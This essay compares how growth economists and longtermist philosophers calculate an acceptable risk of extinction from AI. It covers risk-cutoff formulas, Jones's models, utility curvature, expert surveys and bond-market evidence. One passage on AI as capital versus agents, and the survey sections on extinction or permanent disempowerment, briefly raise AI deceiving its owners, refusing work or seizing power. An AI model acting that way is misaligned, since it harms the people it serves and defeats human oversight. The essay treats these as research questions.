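# Why economists and philosophers reach different verdicts on existential risk from AI

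## The question and the two ways of answering it

Advanced AI could make people far richer and healthier, and it could also kill everyone. Growth economists and longtermist philosophers have both asked how large a chance of extinction is worth taking for those benefits. Their answers differ widely, both between the two groups and within each. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built a model in which, under one set of assumptions, the best policy carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Changing one number, which governs how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, lowers that chance to about 4%. Longtermist arguments, which give great weight to everyone who might live in the far future, can push the acceptable risk towards zero. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), who made some of the early longtermist arguments, calculates in *Optimal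 Timing for Superintelligence* that launching superintelligent AI would raise the life expectancy of people now alive at any risk of annihilation below 97%.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The latter includes futures that people survive but never recover from, such as a permanent tyranny. Most economic models cover only extinction; in Jones's model, the catastrophe kills everyone. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses "catastrophe" to mean an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which is a different event from extinction even if one might lead to the other. A probability from one of these works may therefore mean something different in another.

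### The social planner and the far future

A growth model is a set of equations for what an economy produces, consumes and invests over time. Economists can't get a recommendation from the equations alone, so they add a social planner. This is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to maximise total welfare, given what the economy can do.

The planner needs a utility function, which turns consumption into a number for welfare, and a way of handling chance. The usual way is expected utility, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), explains the arithmetic with a lottery ticket, where a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3. Expected utility does the same sum with welfare in place of pounds, which matters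 because £300 adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a millionaire's.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* compares a planner with two competitors racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The planner has no rival to beat and counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, since both competitors would suffer it. An acceptable risk calculated for a planner is therefore advice to humanity acting together. Humanity seldom acts that way, so the planner's choice is not a forecast of what companies or governments will do.

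Such a planner must also know how bad death is compared with being poorer. Economists take this from the value of a statistical life: the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $10 million, though this is not the price of any particular person's life. Jones spreads that figure over the 40 years a typical 40-year-old might still live and gets about $250,000 for a year of life, or roughly six times average consumption per person. The figure used in US policy has since risen. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives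 $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

These figures come from small risks to individuals, and applying them to the death of everyone is a large step, as Jones acknowledges. His planner is indifferent between losing a tenth of the population for certain and a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it, because each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think the second is much worse.

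Longtermism is the view that today's decisions should give great weight to their effects on the very long-term future. Its strong form gives those effects the most weight. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) takes "the far future" to begin, say, a century from now. Longtermists reason that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today and that their welfare matters just as much. On that view, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

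But their main cases are about how a society should spend its money or how a person should spend a career. They compare bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, with efforts to protect the long-run future. This differs from choosing whether to use a technology that will enrich everyone if it does not kill them. To derive an acceptable level of AI risk from longtermism, one has to put its premises into a model like Jones's, as Jones also does. In that model, if AI does not increase life expectancy and there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, the risk worth taking falls to zero as the discount on the future disappears.

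### Forecast, valuation and decision

How likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and what anyone should do about it are separate questions, but arguments about AI often confuse them. Jones calls the annual risks of 1% and 2% that he feeds into his model "completely made up", so the one-in-three chance of extinction it yields is not his estimate of the danger of AI. Gan takes a 75% figure for an unregulated rush to top-expert-level AI from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it to give his scenario a sense of scale.

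Knowing how likely someone thinks extinction from AI is tells you only a little about the policy they favor, because that also depends on how much risk they would accept. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%. If one would accept up to 35% and the other no more than 5%, the first would go ahead with developing AI and the second would stop. People with different estimates can also favor the same policy. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would both go ahead if both would accept 35%.

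A valuation doesn't settle a decision either. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the claim that far-future effects matter most to the value of our options from the claim that they matter most to what we ought to do. Greaves and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a pond for her football. Wading in might have the best consequences, but the passer-by may refuse. If the child is drowning, the passer-by must wade in. Greaves and MacAskill connect the two claims by adding the principle that morality requires an action when its effects are much better than those of the alternatives and the difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. Someone who rejects that principle can accept their view of the future's value without accepting their view of our duties.

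Bostrom's 97% should be read with the same care. It is a claim about average life expectancy, and it becomes advice only if one assumes that policy should aim at more and better years for people who already exist. Bostrom adopts that standpoint deliberately and leaves the interests of possible future generations for other work.

Gan keeps the parts even more separate. In his scenario, a laboratory that does safety research first, and only then repeats the usual course of development, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8% at the lowest research productivity for which his method's guarantees hold. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan reports both figures but declines to convert one into the other. Most of the difficulties arise because Jones and the longtermists do make this kind of conversion.

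### The risk cutoff

One comparison underlies nearly all of these calculations. Let W0 be expected welfare without AI and W1 welfare with AI when it goes well, and count extinction as zero. If δ is the one-time probability that AI causes extinction, using it offers a chance of 1 − δ of getting W1 and otherwise nothing. AI is worth using when

(1 − δ) × W1 > W0, that is, when δ < 1 − W0/W1.

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner should still use AI. If W0 = 95 and W1 = 100, the cutoff is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. At a risk of 3%, using AI has an expected value of 97, more than the 95 without it. At 10%, the expected value is 90, so the planner should not use AI. Bostrom's figure comes from the same formula, with years of life in place of welfare. An average of 40 remaining years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it gives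 a cutoff of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

W0 is welfare in a world that is already dangerous, with disease, ageing, war and whatever other technologies may do. Bostrom relies heavily on this, pointing out that about 170,000 people already die every day. W1 is welfare if AI succeeds. The simplest version leaves out the intermediate cases, in which AI neither transforms life nor ends it.

Counting extinction as zero is a mostly harmless assumption. If extinction has some other value E, the cutoff becomes (W1 − W0) / (W1 − E), which is the gain from AI divided by the difference in value between the good outcome and extinction. The cutoff depends only on the differences between the three values, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change it. A few variations on the toy case show which changes matter.

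| Change to the toy case | Without AI (W0) | AI goes well (W1) | Extinction (E) | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 100 | 0 | 5% |
| AI brings twice the gain | 95 | 105 | 0 | 9.5% |
| All welfare multiplied by ten | 950 | 1,000 | 0 | 5% |
| 900 added to both surviving futures | 995 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 900 added to all three outcomes | 995 | 1,000 | 900 | 5% |
| Extinction judged worse | 95 | 100 | −100 | 2.5% |

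Multiplying all welfare by ten leaves the cutoff unchanged, because every outcome grows in the same proportion. Population size and the discount rate drop out of Jones's simplest model for the same reason. Adding 900 to both surviving futures lowers the cutoff tenfold, because most of the welfare then depends on survival and hardly any on AI. Very low longtermist cutoffs come from this arithmetic, which assumes both that the far future is very valuable and that success with AI would not make it more so. Caring a great deal about the far future therefore does not by itself make a person cautious about AI. If success also doubled the long-run part, from 900 to 1,800, W1 would be 1,900 and the cutoff about 48%.

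Every dispute between the two literatures is about W0, W1, the probability of catastrophe, or the rule for combining them. Views about consumption, longer lives, discounting and people not yet born affect W0 and W1. Expert forecasts of misaligned AI bear on the probability. People who think that no single probability deserves trust, or that we shouldn't multiply tiny probabilities by enormous values, object to the rule.

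However, a risk below the cutoff shows only that using AI now is better than never using it. If a few years' delay would make AI safer, using it later may be better still. Jones and Bostrom each make this point, and Bostrom spends much of his paper on how long to wait.

### Substantive disputes and artifacts of convention

Some disagreements about the cutoff are about facts or values. Others are artifacts of convention, which disappear when a technical modelling choice changes but beliefs about facts and values stay the same. To test for an artifact, one can write down each side's factual beliefs and values, hold them fixed, and replace the technical choice with another that fits them equally well. If the two sides then agree, the modelling choice caused their disagreement, not different views about AI.

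In the toy case, suppose one modeller sets extinction at zero and another sets it at 900, with W0 and W1 also 900 higher. Their tables look different, but their cutoffs are the same. If the second modeller forgot to adjust the formula and computed 1 − 995/1,000, the resulting 0.5% would be an artifact of that mistake. A modeller who sets extinction at −100 and leaves the other figures alone is making a claim about how bad extinction is, and adding the same number to every figure won't remove that claim.

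Real cases are harder because one number in a model can serve two purposes. Over an endless future, the undiscounted sum of welfare may be infinite for every policy, so a planner cannot use it to rank them. Discounting future welfare solves this problem, but it also gives less weight to later people. A planner who discounts only to keep the sums finite has adopted a convention and should welcome a substitute, whereas one who thinks later welfare matters less has stated a value and will keep the discount even if the mathematics doesn't require it.

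A large swing in the answer also doesn't prove that the cause is a convention. Jones's acceptable risk drops from one in three to 4% when the utility curve bends more sharply. If two economists choose different curves because they disagree about how much good great wealth does, their disagreement is substantive. It isn't substantive if they chose the curves because the algebra was convenient and would agree about wealth when asked directly. We can't tell from the model which is the case, so we have to ask the economists.

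### Two literatures with members in common

"Economist" and "philosopher" refer here to two bodies of writing, and some people belong to both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the economist Partha Dasgupta describes economists as favouring a discount on future well-being and philosophers as insisting on equal weight, but warns that he risks "generalizing wildly". The best counterexample is Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher who was 25 when he published the article that gave rise to the theory of optimal growth, as Attanasio recounts in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*.

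In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The answer affects people not yet born, and he refused to give them less weight. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Without a discount, however, enjoyment summed over all time can be infinite. To avoid this problem, he assumed that there is a highest rate of enjoyment a community can reach or approach, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan that minimised the total shortfall from Bliss over all time. That total can be finite without a discount. He also worked out the discounted case later in the article, so he plainly did not think that analysing discounting mathematically meant endorsing it ethically.

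Ramsey had earlier sounded less strict. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, quoted in Dasgupta's (2023) *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he said of the cooling and death of the world that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". He may have changed his mind over the next three years, or presented a more respectable view in the journal. Dasgupta prefers an explanation he credits to the economist Ken-Ichi Akao, that the talk was about how much Ramsey himself cared for the distant future, while the article was about how much weight a nation should give it.

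## What economists and philosophers expect from AI

Economists have forecast in detail how AI will affect growth, and specialists in existential risk have forecast the risk of catastrophe. Hardly anyone has asked both groups both questions, so any estimate of how much they disagree about the facts has to rely on surveys of different people about different events.

### Growth forecasts

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusual accuracy, and 401 members of the public. Each group answered the same questions about the US economy under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced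 person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does years of research in months or even days. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people.

The economists gave moderate AI progress a probability of 47.4% on average and rapid progress 14.0%, or 61.4% combined. Yet their median forecast of growth, all things considered, was 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. When they assumed rapid progress, their forecast for the late 2040s rose only to 3.5%. The US economy grew faster than that from 1951 to 1973, at about 4.1% a year.

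| Group | Median probability of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49 after rapid progress | Low to high forecasts after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

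The AI experts' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s is half a percentage point higher than the economists'. The AI experts differ more among themselves, with the middle half of their forecasts ranging from 2.1% to 5.5%. No group's median is close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI discuss.

Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% of it is uncertainty within individual forecasts, since each economist gave a range. Another 16% is disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% is disagreement about which level of AI will arrive. This suggests that economists disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about its progress. A second sample is consistent with this. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of computer scientists, economists,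 and industry and policy experts, included an abridged version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast slightly less growth to 2030 if it happened (3.0% against 3.3%).

The survey has several limitations. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and just two of the economists came from the pool of well-known names. Its interface prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have pulled forecasts towards them. "Rapid" also covers a wide range, so two economists who seem to disagree about economics may be imagining different AI systems. Published models differ much more than the survey's medians do. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay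 Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The scenarios have also become dated quickly. In an article published in summer 2026 and translated into Chinese by 冷眸 (2026) as *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones reports that the best models could by then complete half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. That is already close to the software part of the slow scenario for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP answers nine months apart and finds that experts had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, though most only slightly.

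### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason they expected only 3.5% growth from machines that outperform people at most things. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Factories built around a steam engine had to be reorganised, and some had to move, before they could benefit from small electric motors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that companies first have to shift money into computing and data centres, which raises output little until productivity improves. Economists also expected an ageing population, trade wars, lower immigration and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains.

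Their theoretical argument is about bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks, every one of which is essential. Doing more of one task makes up only poorly for doing less of another, so the scarcest task limits the whole. Jones gives a version with only two tasks, one easy to automate and one hard:

output = 1 / (1/easy + 1/hard).

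Suppose output equals 1/(1/easy + 1/hard), where "easy" and "hard" are the amounts done of two tasks. If the economy produces 2 units of each, output is 1. If machines make the easy task unlimited, 1/easy falls to zero and output rises to 2, but no higher. More generally, making some tasks unlimited in this model multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks beforehand. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Doing the same for half of the economy would double output, and doing it for nine-tenths would multiply output by ten.

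This formula helps show how cautious the surveyed economists are. Their forecasts imply that rapid AI progress would make GDP in 2050 about 25% higher than they otherwise expect. The formula gives that result when s is 20%, as if AI made a fifth of the economy's work free and left the rest unchanged. But in the rapid-progress scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks. Bottlenecks alone can't explain so small a gain unless the remaining human work is a very large part of the economy, so the economists must also expect slow adoption and the other headwinds to limit growth considerably.

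Jones and Tonetti test their model on history and find that the main benefit of automation since 1950 has been to move tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Jones and Tonetti relied on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research to determine when each task was automated, a step they call "heroic".

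They then run the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. No economy can have infinite income, so 2060 is best read as the date at which the model breaks down. Even in this extreme case the explosion takes decades, because the last bottlenecks have to be removed first. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) focuses on the near-term conclusion of Jones's article, but Jones thinks annual growth could exceed 5% in the longer term if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link.

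### Ordinary capital or a new workforce

Critics reply that this is a model of better machinery, and that advanced AI will be more like a new population of workers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all of the model's parts. In Jones and Tonetti's version, machines or people perform each task. Coey suggests adding digital workers, so that

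output of a task = (productivity × machines) + (productivity × people) + (productivity × digital workers),

with a separate productivity for each. The number of people grows slowly whatever anyone spends, and that is what holds the economy back. The number of digital workers would grow with investment in AI, so companies could send them wherever human labour is scarce. Coey also notes that the model treats all new ideas alike. A society with a costly bottleneck would aim its research at that bottleneck, and ideas about how to build AI could speed up the production of further ideas in a way that a better tractor can't.

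Part of this dispute is about terminology. Jones and Tonetti already allow machines to replace people completely at any task, so one could describe a digital worker as a machine with high productivity at many tasks and get the same output. The outcome does depend on how many essential tasks digital workers can do and how fast their numbers can grow, which are questions of fact. Digital workers who can do everything would remove the human bottleneck, but if they can do only 90% of the work, the other 10% still limits output, however many digital workers there are.

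The timing of automation is also a factual question. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

The word "agent" implies that AI has aims of its own. A machine in a growth model has none, and it can't refuse to work, deceive its owner or seize power. Treating AI as capital therefore leaves takeover out of the model unless the economist adds it separately, as Jones did in *The A.I. Dilemma* by including a probability of extinction. Many existential-risk specialists instead assume that AI pursues its own goals and that the abilities that produce growth also create the danger. An economist can use the capital model to forecast output and still worry about takeover, but the reasons for worrying have to come from outside the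 model.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

Surveys give different estimates of the risk of an AI disaster partly because they ask about different outcomes. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median estimates of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The published results pool economists with the other experts. Economists made up about a quarter of the expert panel in the February wave, so the pooled median is weak evidence of what economists think.

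Also in February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders and thinkers on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question did not specify a cause, although the survey was mainly about AI. Permanent disempowerment included futures in which everyone survives but people no longer control what happens. One respondent put extinction below 10%, gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, and said that such a future might not be bad.

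Older surveys help show how much estimates depend on who is asked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their median probability for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. A decade earlier, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had polled four groups. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI an average probability of 18%, compared with 8% among the most-cited AI researchers.

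| Who answered | Year | Event | Deadline | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, after slow progress | 2100 | 2% |
| The same panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, after rapid progress | 2100 | 10% |
| Existential-risk specialists | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | 25% |
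| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Philosophy-of-AI conference participants | 2012–13 | "Extremely bad" outcome of human-level AI | None | 18% (mean) |

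Forecasts can depend more on how catastrophe is defined than on which experts are asked. The same LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts, convened by MIT researchers, that counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. That threshold is far below extinction, so a headline about the panel's "catastrophe" has little bearing on extinction risk.

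Using the LEAP figure in a calculation about extinction requires converting it. For Jones's planner, who counts only each person's chance of dying, a 10% chance of losing exactly a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction. The LEAP event also includes larger losses, so 1% is a minimum. A longtermist would reject the conversion, because a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members but not from extinction.

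None of these surveys measures what philosophers in general expect, and no one appears to have asked a representative sample of them how likely an AI catastrophe is. The summit's respondents came because they already cared about the risk, and few of the people at Müller and Bostrom's conference may have been longtermists. For longtermist philosophers, there are only individual estimates, such as Toby Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020) of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century.

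The clearest split is between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't, whatever their profession. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A difference of more than a hundredfold could decide almost any policy, even without considering the value of future generations.

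Expected dates also differ. The summit's respondents gave 2033 as their median year for AI that can do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual jobs, better and more cheaply than people. In spring 2026, LEAP experts gave 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals at non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, but LEAP's date is 17 years later even though its definition leaves out manual work.

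### What interest rates can show

Forecasts in a survey cost their authors nothing if they turn out wrong, whereas investors stand to lose money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer higher rates. A simplified formula from growth theory combines the two effects:

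real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + m.

Here ρ is pure time preference, γ is utility curvature, g is expected growth in consumption and m is the annual probability of extinction. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% adds eight percentage points to the rate. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one point. Yet real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it.

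Low interest rates are strong evidence against investors being sure of a boom or a disaster, but much weaker evidence against their seeing a modest chance of either. Suppose investors thought there was a 10% chance that within 30 years AI would either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that another dollar was worthless. A 30-year bond would be useless to them in those cases, so its price should fall by about 10%. This would raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among the other changes in bond yields. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.3 points. An existential-risk specialist who sees a 25% chance of disaster by 2100 would therefore not expect very high rates today.

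Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the theory also depends on what kind of growth AI brings. If AI brings new kinds of goods, such as cures that no one can buy now, a dollar may do more good later than today, which would give people a reason to save.

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that yields would rise if investors saw the releases as bringing a boom or a disaster closer. Under a standard model,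 the falls imply that the average release lowered investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or else lowered their estimate of the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points.

These effects are hard to believe when added up. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) calculates from Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 estimates that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together would imply that the annual probability of "bliss or doom" fell by three percentage points. For it to fall that far, investors would have had to start at 3% a year or more, which compounds to about a 60% chance of one extreme or the other over 30 years. Bond traders are unlikely to have believed this in 2022. Björkegren also added releases of models whose weights anyone can download to the analysis. Yields rose around those releases, and the effect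 across both kinds together was roughly zero.

A fall in yields could have other causes. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, which makes US debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would cut yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes another explanation from the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, where households differ in what they own, the safe interest rate can fall almost to zero while AI lifts growth from 2% to 11%. His earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), modeled households competing for wealth before AI arrives, which pushes rates up.

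Bond prices give some evidence that investors react to AI news, but they don't show what investors expect from AI. Even a clear rise in interest rates would not resolve the disagreement between an economist who expects a boom and a specialist who expects a disaster, because both expectations raise rates.

### Modest growth and the tolerance of risk

An economist who expects little growth from AI should, other things being equal, accept less existential risk from it than an enthusiast would. In the cutoff formula, 1 − W0/W1, a smaller gain from AI means a smaller W1 and therefore a lower acceptable risk.

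A rough calculation shows how much the acceptable risk of extinction depends on the expected economic gain. It uses Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, and assumes logarithmic utility and an immediate, permanent gain. Welfare per year is then 6 at today's consumption, and multiplying consumption by k adds the natural logarithm of k. If AI raises consumption by 25%, the extra GDP that the surveyed economists expect by 2050 after rapid progress, welfare rises to 6.22 and the risk cutoff is about 3.6%. If AI raises consumption tenfold, welfare rises to 8.3 and the cutoff is about 28%. Someone who expects the tenfold gain should therefore accept a 10% risk of extinction, while an economist who expects the 25% gain should not.

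An economist who expects modest growth and is still relaxed about AI must therefore have another reason. They may think the danger is low, expect a benefit that GDP largely misses, such as longer lives, or rely on an assumption about how to weigh the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares growth and existential risk across many scenarios and concludes that society underinvests in AI safety even if utility is logarithmic, which means the benefits of growth have no ceiling.

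Slow adoption might make AI less dangerous as well as less profitable, since people would keep control of essential work for longer and have time to correct mistakes. That is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence, which the bottleneck argument doesn't provide. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) warns that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its dangers forward. AI has to strengthen almost every link in the chain to make the economy much richer, but someone using AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory has to break only one.

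## Utility curvature: how much extra consumption is worth

The 28% cutoff for a tenfold rise in consumption assumed logarithmic utility, which belongs to a family of utility curves that differ only in their curvature, γ. The higher γ is, the faster an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to 1/2^γ of what it was. An extra dollar therefore does half as much good for someone twice as rich if γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much if γ = 2, and an eighth as much if γ = 3.

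In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the journal version of his 2023 paper, Jones asks under what conditions AI progress should continue or stop. He uses two models, and γ matters a great deal in both.

### Running AI until life is too valuable to risk

In the simpler model, the planner decides only how long to run AI. Running it raises consumption at a rate g per year and brings an annual probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person is c = c₀e^(gT), where c₀ is consumption today, and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. The planner picks T, and if humanity survives, each person consumes c every year from then on.

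The planner therefore chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the utility of a year's consumption and death counts as zero. Consider what one more year of AI does. It brings a probability δ of losing u(c), so it costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility, so it gains g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when they are equal, which happens when

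v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American today, who consumes about $40,000 a year, Jones derives a v of roughly 6 from the value of a statistical life. When γ is 1 or more, v rises as people get richer, because they lose more by dying and gain less from extra money.

Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and the planner should run AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How rich people are by then depends on γ. If we measure consumption in multiples of today's level and choose each curve so that v is 6 today, the formulas are

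γ = 1: v = 6 + ln c

γ = 2: v = 7c − 1

γ = 3: v = 6.5c² − 0.5.

With γ = 1, v reaches 10 when ln c rises from 0 to 4, so consumption must grow about 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a roughly one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, a rise of only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries an extinction risk of about 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and a risk of about 2%.

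If AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2%, then g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns AI on under any of the three curves. That holds even for people with logarithmic utility, who would take the one-in-three gamble when δ is 1%. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Jones is a fellow, quotes his surprise that they would take it at all.

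Making AI safer can increase the total risk the planner accepts. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner with γ = 1 runs AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%, because the planner runs AI for so much longer. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%. Someone who is sure that γ is at least 2 can therefore put a rough upper limit on the total risk this model can justify, without knowing the annual risk.

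Income also affects how much risk people would accept. For a person who consumes half as much as the average American and has γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7 × 0.5 − 1, or 2.5 years of consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, the average American would stop at once, but the poorer person would want to continue until their consumption had risen by about 70%. Jones suggests, according to SIEPR, that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI. Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

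### A single gamble for unlimited wealth

In the second model, the planner chooses between using AI and never using it. Using it carries a one-time risk of immediate extinction, but if humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. Jones also considers an economic "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The risk cutoffs below assume that AI does not improve health. They are much higher if AI also lengthens lives.

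| γ | Utility of a year today | Highest possible utility of a year | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 6 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate logarithmic utility. When γ is exactly 1, utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption is infinitely good and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

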